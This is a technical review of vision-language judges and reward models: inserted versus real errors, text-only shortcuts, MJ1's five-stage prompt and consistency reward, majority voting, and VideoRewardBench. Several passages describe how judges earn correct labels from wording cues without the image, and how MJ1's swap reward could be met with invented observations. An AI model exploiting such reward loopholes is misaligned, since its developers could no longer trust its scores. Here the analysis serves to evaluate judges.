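Training on existing pairs helped by far the most with inserted slips, which a judge can often find without the image. The 2B version of Qwen3-VL gained 30.6 points on slips and none on visual errors. On real failures, the average gain was only about four points. Adding pairs with real failures raised the score on short solutions by another four points and lowered the score on slips. Pairs from POVID make up only about 6% of the existing data, so this isn't a clean test of inserted errors. But the results do show that a model can become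 much better at finding inserted slips while remaining poor at judging real failures.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, ran a more controlled experiment, though with text only and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained the models on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudokus. They inserted errors in a fifth of the solutions, each followed by an announcement of the mistake and the correct step. To test the models, they gave them solutions that broke off right after an error and checked whether the models announced it in the next line. The real errors came from a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

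| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Real errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The inserted errors were of the same kind as real ones. For multiplication, the researchers took 100 solutions with real errors from each model and drew 10,000 artificial errors for each. For gemma-3, 99% of the real errors exactly matched an artificial one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the context makes the difference. A model makes a real mistake where the wrong step is likely for that model, while an inserted mistake can appear anywhere and may stand out because it is unexpected.

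This is especially worrying for the self-trained judge, because it has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answers. If Llama associates kitchens with kettles, it may describe one that isn't there and then miss the error when it judges the caption. A detail that it changed on instruction may be easier to detect. The analogy is limited, because a judge sees a better answer next to the worse one, while the small models had nothing to compare their errors with.

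There is some evidence from VLMs too. Li, Fan and colleagues first trained their scoring layer on altered captions, and it selected better captions after they retrained it on the answering model's own mistakes.

*Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its researchers trained a reward model on hallucinations provoked with a controlled perturbation, and found these hallucinations "broadly similar" to natural ones in how they related to the objects in the image. Errors provoked this way still come from the model's ordinary process of writing an answer, so they may be more realistic than errors the model adds on request. However, the comparison covers only the errors themselves, and in the multiplication experiment similar errors did not guarantee recognition.

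### Traces of editing

A critic can also get the right label without checking any facts if the altered answers share some other feature. In *Mycelium*, a review of methods for detecting hallucinations in text, Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out that how a benchmark is built determines which signals a detector can use. The published examples of training pairs contain several such features.

In the following three examples, a judge could identify the altered answer without looking at the picture. In one of MR. Judge's examples, the original answer to a counting question is "The answer is 1", while the altered answer explains in two sentences how it arrived at 2. If many pairs look like this, a judge can learn to prefer the terse answer. Another altered answer, to a geometry question, refers to its own "flawed logic" and states that its result is not correct. The self-trained judge's example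 of a changed caption describes brick facades that "absorb the evening moonlight".

When MR. Judge's questions have three or four answers, a judge can use another shortcut and find the original answer by taking a majority vote on each detail. Suppose the original describes two red mugs beside a lamp. One altered answer has three mugs, another has blue mugs, and a third has a clock in place of the lamp. Most of the answers still agree with the original on every detail, and putting them in random order doesn't change that. The shortcut doesn't work on VL-RewardBench, which always shows two answers, so it can't have inflated the reported scores, but it may have wasted part of the training.

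Running the finished judge without the image would test whether it has learned to use the wording, since it would then still find most of the altered answers. None of the three papers on judges reports this test, so we don't know how much their critics rely on such clues. MR. Judge's 83.2% on hallucination shows that it has learned more than the quirks of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, because other models and people produced the test pairs. But some clues, such as an extra sentence at the end of an otherwise identical description, could occur in both the training data and the test pairs.

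A developer can reduce the traces by having the same model write both answers. *Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this for a detector that marks individual words. A model with 397 billion parameters writes a faithful description and an altered version in one output, and the researchers mix these examples with real ones. They still expect the detector to learn what "generator-style hallucinations" look like, but the real mistakes can at least help it learn other patterns too.

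## MJ1: making the judge check the image

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested how well scalar reward models can judge from the text alone by removing the images in training, testing or both. They trained InternVL2-8B separately on three preference datasets and tested each model on other pairs from the same dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Image in training | Image in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
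|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

Models that never received an image lost only 1.2 points on average. On POVID, a model without images distinguished the original answer from the copy with inserted errors in 99.5% of pairs. The RLHF-V result is more surprising, because its annotators rewrote only the faulty passages. Answer length explains little of this, since accuracy without images fell only slightly when the researchers balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers.

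These cues don't carry over to other datasets. Models trained with images averaged 91.4% accuracy on their own dataset but 68.1% on the other two. On pairs from those other datasets, they were 39.5 points less accurate when a text-only model with the same training had misjudged the pair than when it had judged correctly. Some of the misjudged pairs are probably hard or mislabelled, but a gap this large suggests that both models rely on many of the same cues. Giving more weight in training to pairs that a text-only model gets wrong raised accuracy on the other datasets to 78.5%. LLaVA-Critic and R1-Reward were each trained on two of the three datasets, so they may have learned the same shortcuts.

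### Missing, mismatched and edited images

Generative judges also neglect the image, though to very different degrees. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had judges score answers from 1 to 10, first with the right image and then with a black image or an unrelated one. They wrote and filtered the questions so that judging the answers would require the image. If a score falls from y to ŷ, the drop counts as (y − ŷ) / (y − 1), so a fall from 9 to 5 counts as 0.5 and a fall to 1 counts as 1. A rise counts as 0.

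| Judge | Average drop, black image | Average drop, unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 |

With a black image, GPT-4.1 mini lowers its scores on average by the equivalent of a 9 falling to about 8.6. GPT-5.1's scores drop by an average of only 0.20 even when the researchers remove both the image and the question. Neither size nor critic training reliably solves the problem, since the larger LLaVA-Critic does worse than the smaller one.

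These judges had to give a number even when they had nothing to base it on. When Lee and colleagues let them decline, GPT-5 mini did so in 17% of cases and LLaVA-Critic-7B in 6.5%. The drop was no larger in the remaining cases, so being unable to decline doesn't explain the result.

A harder test changes the image so that the correct verdict changes too. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, inserted a false visual statement, such as the wrong value for a bar in a chart, into a written solution and then edited the image to make the statement true. On average, nine judges changed their verdicts after 41% of these edits, compared with about 4% when the researchers only re-encoded the image.

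A judge can evidently use the original image and still fail to respond to a change in it, so this result is not necessarily evidence of widespread neglect of the image. The researchers also had the judges score the correct and the false solution with the original image. On 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-11B gave the correct solution the higher score every time, yet it never changed its verdict after an edit.

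Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that most of the judges use the image, though often by a small margin. Averaged over four datasets, seven of the nine judges preferred the correct solution at most 65% of the time. Without images, no judge exceeded 64% on any dataset, and even that rate was compatible with guessing. They also cite work by Zou and colleagues in which adding the image raised judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench by less than 5%.

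### The order of MJ1's reasoning

In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), of the company Haize Labs, tried to make a judge use the image by fixing the order in which it writes its evaluation. They cite evidence that a VLM pays less attention to an image as the text it writes gets longer, though they didn't measure attention in MJ1 itself. Since a judge usually gives its verdict last, they have MJ1 describe the images first.

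The table follows an invented example in which a user asks a model to turn a red car blue and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged. Each answer contains an edited photograph and a sentence about it.

| Stage | What MJ1 writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | What the original image and each answer's image show | The original has two bicycles beside the car. Answer A has two, answer B has one. |
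| Claims | Statements in each answer that it can check | Both answers state that only the car's colour changed. |
| Verification | Whether each claim fits the observations | The claim is true of A and false of B. |
| Evaluation | A comparison on criteria for the task | Both cars are blue, but A preserves the scene better. |
| Scores | Two different whole numbers from 1 to 10 | 9 for A, 5 for B |

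The third stage compares the claims with the judge's own description. If MJ1 overlooks the missing bicycle in the first stage, it will probably confirm B's false claim in the third. When extra analysis steps reduced GPT-4V's agreement with people, Chen and colleagues blamed the same kind of early misreading. MJ1 still has the image in its input and could correct itself, but the format doesn't require it to check the image again.

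### What the consistency reward compares

Kumar and colleagues reward MJ1 for preferring the same answer when the order of the two answers is swapped. They added this reward because the model chose answer A about twice as often as answer B in training, although the labels were balanced.

The test repeats only the final comparison and the scores. After MJ1 has written an evaluation, the program swaps the answers in the input and exchanges the labels A and B in the observations, claims and verification. It then deletes the comparison and scores, and MJ1 writes them again. If MJ1 first scored A higher, it should now score B higher, because the same answer is now labeled B.

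The complete reward is

reward = format + correctness + consistency,

where format is worth up to 0.2 and the other two terms are each 0 or 1.

| Output with full format reward | Preference follows the answer after the swap | Preference doesn't follow the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Wrong verdict | 1.2 | 0.2 |

As described, a consistently wrong judgment receives the same reward as a correct one that changes with the order of the responses. R1-Reward's consistency term avoids this by requiring a correct verdict.

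Kumar and colleagues call the reward "counterfactual", but only the order of the answers changes, not the images. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would pass this check without using the image. They acknowledge that a model could also earn the reward with coherent but invented observations, but they consider this difficult because the model must write its observations before reaching a verdict.

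The paper's argument is weak on this point, because the program keeps the observations and only changes their labels. Suppose MJ1 reports a defect that isn't in answer A's image. After the swap, the text attributes the same false defect to B, and MJ1 can reverse its preference perfectly. The test also misses position bias in the first three stages, because if MJ1 describes the first answer more carefully, that answer keeps its better description after the swap.

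### The reinforcement-learning setup

MJ1 is a trained version of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters split into many blocks and uses about 3 billion of them for any one token. It needs much less computation per token than an ordinary model of its size, but a developer still has to store all 30 billion.

Kumar and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning on another model's written evaluations to teach MJ1 the format. They then trained it with GRPO, using groups of 64 outputs made up of 32 evaluations of a pair and a swapped continuation of each one. They subtracted the group's mean reward from each reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation. They skipped a pair if all 32 original verdicts were wrong, so that MJ1 wouldn't learn from differences in format alone. An output without readable scores got no reward, however good its format.

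The consistency term also makes easy pairs more useful. Even when every verdict in a group is correct, some may fail the swap test, and the model can learn from the difference.

The training data has about 70,000 pairs: 38,000 on image editing, 20,000 from RLAIF-V for reasoning, and 12,000 on images generated from text.

### Multimodal RewardBench 2

Kumar and colleagues evaluated MJ1 on Multimodal RewardBench 2, which Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, built for judges of both text and images. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks:

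- Text-to-image: which generated image better fits a written request.
- Image editing: which edit follows the instruction and preserves the rest of the image.
- Interleaved generation: which mixture of text and images, such as an illustrated guide, is better.
- Reasoning: which solution to a visual problem is better, where solutions may include sketches or other images.

For the first three tasks, the researchers began by removing easy pairs. Nine models judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept a pair only if fewer than 90% of the 18 verdicts agreed. Unlike VL-RewardBench's filter, this rule removes near-unanimous pairs whether the models were right or wrong, so it should disadvantage the filter models less.

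Three annotators, paid $85 an hour, then compared each pair on a seven-point scale. The researchers dropped pairs with large disagreements, unclear preferences or tied votes, which left about half. Annotators agreed on about 95% of the remaining pairs. Agreement was this high partly because of the filtering, so comparing judges with this figure exaggerates how far they are behind people on ordinary pairs.

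The reasoning labels come from a different procedure, in which annotators checked the reasoning in individual solutions that had reached the right answer. A solution could be preferred only if all three annotators found no major errors in it. The rejected solution either had a wrong answer or reached the right one through reasoning that all three considered seriously flawed.

Hu and colleagues tested every judge with the answers in both orders and counted the two verdicts separately, so a judge that always chooses the first answer gets 50%. They found that judges with higher scores made better choices among eight answers. When GPT-5 chose the answer, GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of reasoning questions rose from 32% to 45%.

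### MJ1 against larger models

The results are in percent, and MJ1's untrained base model is in the first row.

| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 60.0 | 59.5 | 57.3 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
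| MJ1 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 73.5 | 76.4 | 77.0 |

MJ1, a judge with 3 billion active parameters, gained 18.5 points over its base model. Its average lead over Gemini 3 Pro is only 0.7 points, about one standard error of a single score, so the two are effectively level overall. MJ1 is clearly better on generated images, while Gemini 3 Pro is ahead on interleaved answers and reasoning. MJ1 improved by 16 points on interleaved answers even though its training data has no category for them.

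The scores for the prompted models date from January 2026 or earlier. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores don't show whether MJ1 still matches the best judges. In October 2026, Li, Fan and colleagues reported 64.6% for a VLM prompted as a judge and 59.9% for the scoring layer they built on the same VLM and trained without human labels.

### How much comes from the prompt

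Kumar and colleagues tested the five-stage prompt on the untrained base model, using 500 editing pairs and 500 reasoning pairs. The table also includes the base model's score with Hu and colleagues' prompt.

| Judge | Pairs per task | Editing (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, open-ended prompt | 500 | 62.4 | 53.4 |
| Untrained, MJ1's prompt | 500 | 66.2 | 55.1 |
| Untrained, Hu and colleagues' prompt | 1,000 | 59.5 | 57.3 |
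| MJ1 after training | 1,000 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

The structured prompt added 3.8 points on editing and 1.7 on reasoning. If it changed whether the verdict was correct on a fifth of the pairs, the standard error of each gain would be about two points. The editing gain therefore suggests a real improvement, but the reasoning gain could easily be chance. On reasoning, the base model scored higher with Hu and colleagues' prompt, though on a larger set of pairs.

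Lee and colleagues found a similar benefit from a prompt that makes the judge inspect each input separately. The prompt raised the average score over nine tests of missing, mismatched or harmlessly altered inputs from 0.660 to 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B in reasoning mode, and from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini. LLaVA-Critic-7B's score hardly changed, and a shorter instruction to check every input lowered it from 0.647 to 0.600.

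Training accounts for much more of MJ1's improvement than the prompt does. With the same prompt, the trained model scored about 12 points higher than the untrained one on editing and 21 points higher on reasoning, allowing for the different numbers of pairs. The researchers didn't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning, the correctness reward and the consistency reward. They also didn't train a judge on the same pairs without the five stages, so the gain may have little to do with checking the image.

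Preference training can raise accuracy on these tasks without MJ1's format. Hu and colleagues tested EditReward, a reward model trained on human preferences for edited images. It scored 67.2% on single-image edits, while its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 57.8%.

Reducing position bias may account for another part of the gain. A judge that chooses A twice as often as B behaves like one that automatically answers A on a third of pairs and is unbiased on the rest. It would be right on only half of that third. If it is right on 77% of the other pairs, its overall accuracy is 68%, so removing the bias would add nine points even if the judge used the images no better. Kumar and colleagues report that the consistency reward brought the choices close to an even split, but not how much accuracy this added.

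In their other ablation, the researchers gave the untrained model the right images, images from other examples, or a blank grey square. Consistency after the swap was highest with the right images and lowest with the wrong ones. Accuracy was near chance with both the wrong and the blank images. They take this as evidence that consistency reflects how much the model uses the image. But in editing, the images are the answers, so removing them leaves very little to judge. The test also involved no training, so it can't show that rewarding consistency makes a model use images more.

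### Perception or judgment

Li, Wei and colleagues concluded in 2024 that basic perception limits judges more than reasoning does. The newer tests suggest that judges also make poor use of what they perceive. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B lowered its scores much more for an unrelated image than for a black one. It can often detect that an image doesn't fit the answer, yet it gives high scores when the image contains no evidence.

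On the reasoning pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, judges also tend to favor solutions that include images. GPT-5 chose correctly 88% of the time when the better solution included an image and the worse one had only text, but 39% of the time when the reverse was true. The gap was 18 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 36 points for MJ1's base model. MJ1's large gain on reasoning might come partly from losing this preference, but Kumar and colleagues don't break down the result this way.

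Perception still matters in some cases. Judges of generated and edited images do worse when both images in a pair come from the same model. On text-to-image pairs, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 70.4% when the images came from one model and 79.7% when they came from different models. Images from one model probably differ in smaller details, but their similar style and quality also give the judge fewer other clues.

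Khanbayov and Kurban can't settle the question with their edited images either, because a judge may fail to detect an edit or detect it but give it too little weight. They did find some errors that came from scoring. On a set of yes-or-no questions about charts, three of the four judges they checked scored correct solutions ending in "yes" far higher than equally correct ones ending in "no".

Researchers could separate the two causes by replacing MJ1's observations with human-checked descriptions and leaving the later stages unchanged. If accuracy rose sharply, most of MJ1's remaining errors would come from perception. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested MM-RLHF-Reward-7B with human critiques, but those critiques contained both observations and judgments, so the test doesn't separate the two causes.

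## VideoRewardBench: voting over repeated verdicts and transfer to video

A judge that misreads an image in one run may read it correctly in the next, so majority voting over several verdicts could make it more accurate. Voting needs no training, but nine verdicts take nine times as much compute as one. An early test on images gave mixed results.

Li, Wei and colleagues ran that test on VL-RewardBench in 2024, with one to nine verdicts per pair and the answers in random order each time. Going from one verdict to seven raised GPT-4o's macro average from 60.3% to 62.7%, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed about the same. Going from one verdict to five lowered the scores of two open models, Qwen2-VL-72B by 1.7 points and Molmo-72B by 2.6.

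Li, Wei and colleagues concluded that voting helps larger models and may harm smaller ones. This is odd, since both models that lost accuracy in their examples have 72 billion parameters. In 2025, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who built VideoRewardBench to test judges of answers about videos, attributed the losses to the sampling settings instead. Li, Wei and colleagues had set both temperature and top-p to 0.2, after finding that these settings made little difference.

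### What the sampling settings do

A language model draws each token at random from a probability distribution, and the temperature T reshapes that distribution before the draw. If token i has probability p_i at a temperature of 1, its new probability is

p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T), summed over all tokens j.

Suppose a judge gives verdict A a probability of 60% and verdict B 40%. At T = 0.2 the exponent is 5, which raises A's probability to 88%. Top-p then keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them until their total probability reaches the chosen value, here 0.2. A alone exceeds that value, so the judge prints A every time.

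With these settings, a judge given the same pair in the same order will write almost the same text in every run, so most of the variation between the 2024 verdicts must have come from the order of the answers. If only the order varies, voting can't change the expected accuracy, because the judge still has a 50% chance of being right on the pairs where position decides the verdict.

This explains why voting would not help, but not why it would hurt. Part of the loss could be chance. If position decides the verdict on 40% of the pairs, the change in macro average from one vote to five has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so a drop of 1.7 points is unremarkable. A drop of 2.6 is less likely, but the researchers chose it from several models as a notable example. GPT-4o's gain of 2.4 points is subject to the same kind of noise.

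### Voting gains on video

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues sampled one to nine verdicts per pair at a temperature of 1.0 and reversed the order of the answers in half the samples. They report the following gains from sampling nine verdicts instead of one.

| Judge | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| R1-Reward | 14.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.6 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 5.5 |
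| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 0.9 |

The paper writes these gains as percentages, but they are almost certainly percentage points. Where its tables allow a check, the same wording refers to a difference in points. For example, R1-Reward scores 39.0% and its base model 54.6%, which the paper describes as a 15.6% drop in accuracy.

Majority voting improved all the generative judges, but the gains did not rise steadily with the number of verdicts. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained 2 points with five verdicts and only 0.9 with nine. Voting did not help the semi-scalar MM-RLHF-Reward, which improved only when its scores were summed instead.

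Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that critics trained with reinforcement learning benefit much more from voting. But when they increased the number of samples to 21, R1-Reward and its base model, which had no critic training, levelled off at similar scores. R1-Reward gained more because it started lower.

### Voting against one greedy verdict

The gains in the table are relative to a single verdict sampled at a temperature of 1.0. A developer who wants only one verdict would normally use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step and can be much more accurate. If a judge gives the correct verdict a probability of 70%, greedy decoding always returns it, while one sampled verdict is right 70% of the time. A majority vote over nine independent samples is right 90% of the time, which is 20 points better than one sample but still worse than one greedy verdict.

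Something like this happened to LLaVA-Critic-72B. At a temperature of 1.0, it stayed below its greedy accuracy however many verdicts the researchers collected, up to nine. At 0.5, it passed its greedy accuracy only with nine verdicts. The 7-billion-parameter version also did considerably better at 0.5 than at 1.0. These results are in some tension with the researchers' advice that 1.0 suits most of these judges. A temperature of 0.2 with a top-p of 0.2 makes the verdicts too similar for voting to matter, while a temperature of 1.0 can add more errors than voting removes.

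Voting can help more when a judge reasons before giving its verdict. If a judge gives its verdict immediately, repeated sampling only estimates its probabilities for A and B. Greedy decoding already picks the more probable verdict, and a developer with access to the token probabilities can read both from a single run. A judge that reasons first may reach A through one line of reasoning and B through another. Greedy decoding follows only one line of reasoning, which may not reach the same verdict as most of the others.

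The gains on video may also come from reversing the answer order. A single verdict uses only one order, so comparing one verdict with nine mixes the effect of repetition with the effect of balancing position bias.

### When more votes make a judge worse

If each of five verdicts is right with probability p, and they are independent, the majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

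The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five correct verdicts. For p = 0.6 they are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 68.3%. For p = 0.4 the total is 31.7%. Voting therefore raises accuracy when p is above 0.5 and lowers it when p is below 0.5.

| Accuracy of one verdict | Five votes | Fifteen votes |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.7% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 78.7% |
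| 70% | 83.7% | 95.0% |

VL-RewardBench is poorly suited to testing voting for this reason. Most of its pairs were included because four small models misjudged them, so a model with similar weaknesses will often be right less than half the time on a given pair. Adding votes then makes the majority verdict more likely to be wrong. The 2024 results fit this explanation fairly well. Voting improved the accuracy of GPT-4o, which scored above 60%, and reduced that of Qwen2-VL-72B and Molmo-72B, which scored below 50%. GPT-4o-mini, at about 45%, hardly changed.

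The benchmark's main results already use five votes per pair, so voting pushed some published scores further below chance. Adding back the reported losses gives single-verdict scores of about 44.7% for Qwen2-VL-72B (43.0% with voting) and 46.3% for Molmo-72B (43.7% with voting).

Either the filter or the sampling settings could explain the losses, and rerunning the same open models at a temperature of 1.0 would help show which. The losses should grow if the filter is responsible, because the votes would be more independent, and turn into gains if the low temperature is responsible. The video experiment can't settle this because it used different pairs and mostly different models.

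An average above 50% doesn't guarantee a gain either. The formula assumes that the judge has the same chance of being right on every pair, but real judges do well on some pairs and get others wrong in every run. Three hypothetical judges have the same single-verdict accuracy.

| Chance of a right verdict | One verdict | Five votes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every pair | 60% | 68.3% |
| 100% on three-fifths of the pairs, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60.0% |
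| 95% on half of the pairs, 25% on the other half | 60% | 55.1% |

In the last two rows, the votes are correlated across the test. One wrong verdict on a pair makes another wrong verdict on that pair more likely, since both come from the same misunderstanding. If a judge fails to see a bicycle in a photograph, it will usually make the same mistake when asked again. Voting makes the last judge less accurate, even though most of its verdicts are right, because its accuracy falls more on difficult pairs than it can rise on easy ones.

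### Fifteen verdicts from R1-Reward

Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared a vote over 15 verdicts, sampled at a temperature of 1.0, with a single verdict from greedy decoding, which is the comparison that matters to a user. All figures are percentages.

| Test | One greedy verdict | 15 votes |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, macro average | 71.4 | 76.4 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 82.2 | 83.3 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench, accuracy | 80.6 | 86.5 |
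| MM-RLHF-RewardBench, Acc+ | 54.4 | 67.4 |

Voting beat the greedy verdict on every test, and most of the improvement came within the first five votes. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, five votes already gave 85.3%. The large rise in Acc+ amounts to only six more examples out of 46.

The gain from voting is smallest on the largest benchmark, where 15 votes raised R1-Reward's accuracy from 82.2% to 83.3%. If the votes were independent and each had an 82.2% chance of being right, 15 of them would bring its accuracy above 99%. Its errors are therefore mostly stable, meaning that the judge tends to get the same pairs wrong each time.

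The gains also vary by subject. On VL-RewardBench, reasoning improved most, from 64.8% to 73.7%, or about 28 more pairs judged correctly. On Multimodal RewardBench, coding rose from 79.6% to 85.8%, while mathematics fell from 83.1% to 81.3%. It would be hard to use results on one of these tests to predict where voting will help on another.

With 15 votes, R1-Reward beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet's single verdict on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, though its lead in Acc+ is only one example. Claude also gained more than ten points from voting on videos, so a fair comparison would give both judges the same number of votes.

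### MR. Judge with five and ten votes

Pi and colleagues sampled five and ten verdicts from MR. Judge at a temperature of 0.9. These are its macro averages on VL-RewardBench, in percent.

| Judge | One verdict | Five votes | Ten votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR. Judge-3B | 66.9 | 71.1 | 71.8 |
| MR. Judge-7B | 71.1 | 72.5 | 74.3 |

Overall accuracy rose by about four points for both judges, to 76.3% and 79.5%. Some of the gain may again be accuracy that the single verdict lost to sampling noise, since the description of this experiment doesn't specify whether that verdict was greedy or sampled.

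Five votes from the 3B judge match one verdict from the 7B judge. If the compute per verdict is roughly proportional to model size, the five votes take about twice as much compute, so the 7B judge is more efficient here. A developer without enough memory to run it may still prefer the 3B judge.

Using ten votes is slightly wasteful because they can split 5–5. If a random choice breaks the tie, ten independent votes are exactly as accurate on average as nine.

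The 3B judge's reasoning score also shows the limit of voting. One verdict was right on 54.1% of the reasoning pairs, five votes on 57.8%, and ten on 57.6%. If each verdict independently had a 54% chance of being right on every pair, ten votes should have raised accuracy to about 60%. The judge probably gets some of these pairs right nearly every time and is consistently wrong about others.

### "Any correct" with two options

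Zhang, Lu and colleagues also counted a pair as correct if at least one of the 15 verdicts was right. By this measure R1-Reward came close to 100%, which they took as a sign that it "has the potential to perfectly classify all samples".

The measure is nearly worthless for a choice between two answers. Fifteen coin tosses would produce the right verdict at least once with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁵, or 99.997%. Even a judge that is right in only 20% of runs would get 96.5%. A judge that is right in 80% of runs would likewise give at least one wrong verdict in 15 on 96.5% of pairs, but that would not show a potential to misclassify every pair.

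The measure makes more sense for problems with many possible answers. Guessing would rarely solve a difficult equation even once in 15 attempts, and if a model does, a program may be able to check which attempt is right. With two options and no label, a developer can't identify the one correct verdict out of 15. The near-perfect score still shows that R1-Reward is rarely wrong in all 15 runs, so even where it makes stable errors, it usually reaches the correct verdict at least once.

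### How Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built VideoRewardBench

VideoRewardBench has 1,563 preference pairs on 1,482 videos. The videos are up to ten minutes long, and about 60% last a minute or less. Earlier benchmarks had at most 100 different questions about videos, and MM-RLHF-RewardBench had ten.

| Category | Pairs | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Long descriptions | 283 | Majority of three annotators |
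| Short answers | 413 | Answer key |
| Knowledge | 238 | Answer key, with a human check of the reasoning |
| Reasoning | 278 | Answer key, with a human check of the reasoning |
| Safety | 351 | Automatic safety score and majority of three annotators |

For knowledge and reasoning, the researchers drew each pair from ten answers by one model, as in Multimodal RewardBench, and dropped questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. The safety questions look harmless as text and become dangerous only with the video. For example, one asks how to develop the device shown, and the preferred answer is a refusal.

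The researchers also tried to make the video necessary. In the short-answer, knowledge and reasoning categories, they removed questions that a strong model could answer without the video, and then questions that Qwen2-VL-7B could answer with it. The first filter blocks the text-only shortcuts that inflate scores on some image datasets, but the second biases the short answers against certain judges. A hundred of the short-answer questions are yes-or-no, and their rejected answer is the opposite of the correct one. Because only questions that Qwen2-VL-7B got wrong survived the filter, the rejected answer to each of these is the one that Qwen2-VL-7B gave.

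Most open models scored below 50% on short answers, as expected if they share some of Qwen2-VL-7B's mistakes. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 38.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge in this category, scored 55.9%. Phi-3.5-Vision scored 7.75%, which is so low that missing verdicts or declared ties seem a more likely explanation than wrong choices.

### Which judges did best on video

The 28 judges comprised 19 models without critic training, six generative critics, two scalar reward models and one semi-scalar model. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 63.6%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 63.2% and LLaVA-Critic-72B with 63.0%. GPT-4o reached 57.0%, which contradicts the abstract's claim that it performed best. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is mainly useful for comparing critics with their base models.

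All open critics trailed the best proprietary judge, Gemini, but LLaVA-Critic-72B was only 0.6 points behind, about half a standard error. It did much better than Gemini on safety, scoring 88.0% against 62.7%, but worse on the other 1,212 pairs, where their category scores work out to 55.8% for the critic and 63.9% for Gemini.

Safety generally behaves differently from the other categories. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 80.1% on it and the ten times larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B only 44.7%, although the larger model scored higher in every other category. Since the chosen answer may be a refusal, a judge's bias toward refusals can probably change its score a lot, even if its understanding of the video stays the same.

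### Transfer from images to video

Most of the critics were trained only on images or text, so VideoRewardBench tests whether their skills carry over to video. Each cell in the table gives the base model's accuracy followed by the critic's, in percent. The last column leaves out the safety pairs and is calculated from the category scores.

| Critic | Training | All pairs | Without safety |
|---|---|---|---|
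| LLaVA-Critic-7B | Supervised | 55.2 → 57.1 | 53.0 → 51.2 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | Supervised | 57.6 → 63.0 | 53.1 → 55.8 |
| UnifiedReward | Supervised | 55.2 → 56.6 | 53.0 → 52.4 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 55.2 → 54.4 | 53.0 → 54.1 |
| R1-Reward | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 54.6 → 39.0 | 47.2 → 36.5 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | Scalar | 54.6 → 60.5 | 47.2 → 54.9 |

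Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily give better transfer than other training. On all pairs, the supervised critics score higher than their base models, while those trained with reinforcement learning score lower. Without the safety pairs, this pattern mostly disappears: LLaVA-Critic-7B does slightly worse than its base model, with a drop of 16.5 points on reasoning, and UnifiedReward-Think does slightly better than its base model. UnifiedReward and UnifiedReward-Think are also a weak test of transfer, because their training included videos.

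This leaves R1-Reward as the main evidence against reinforcement learning, but its low score seems to reflect missing verdicts more than poor judgment. It scored below 50%, worse than guessing, in all five categories, from 30.6% on reasoning to 47.9% on safety. A judge could also score this badly by preferring the wrong answers, but a critic that does well on images seems unlikely to do so for every kind of question. The prompt contained up to 64 frames, while R1-Reward had mostly learned from single images, so it may often have failed to finish its reasoning or to print a choice.

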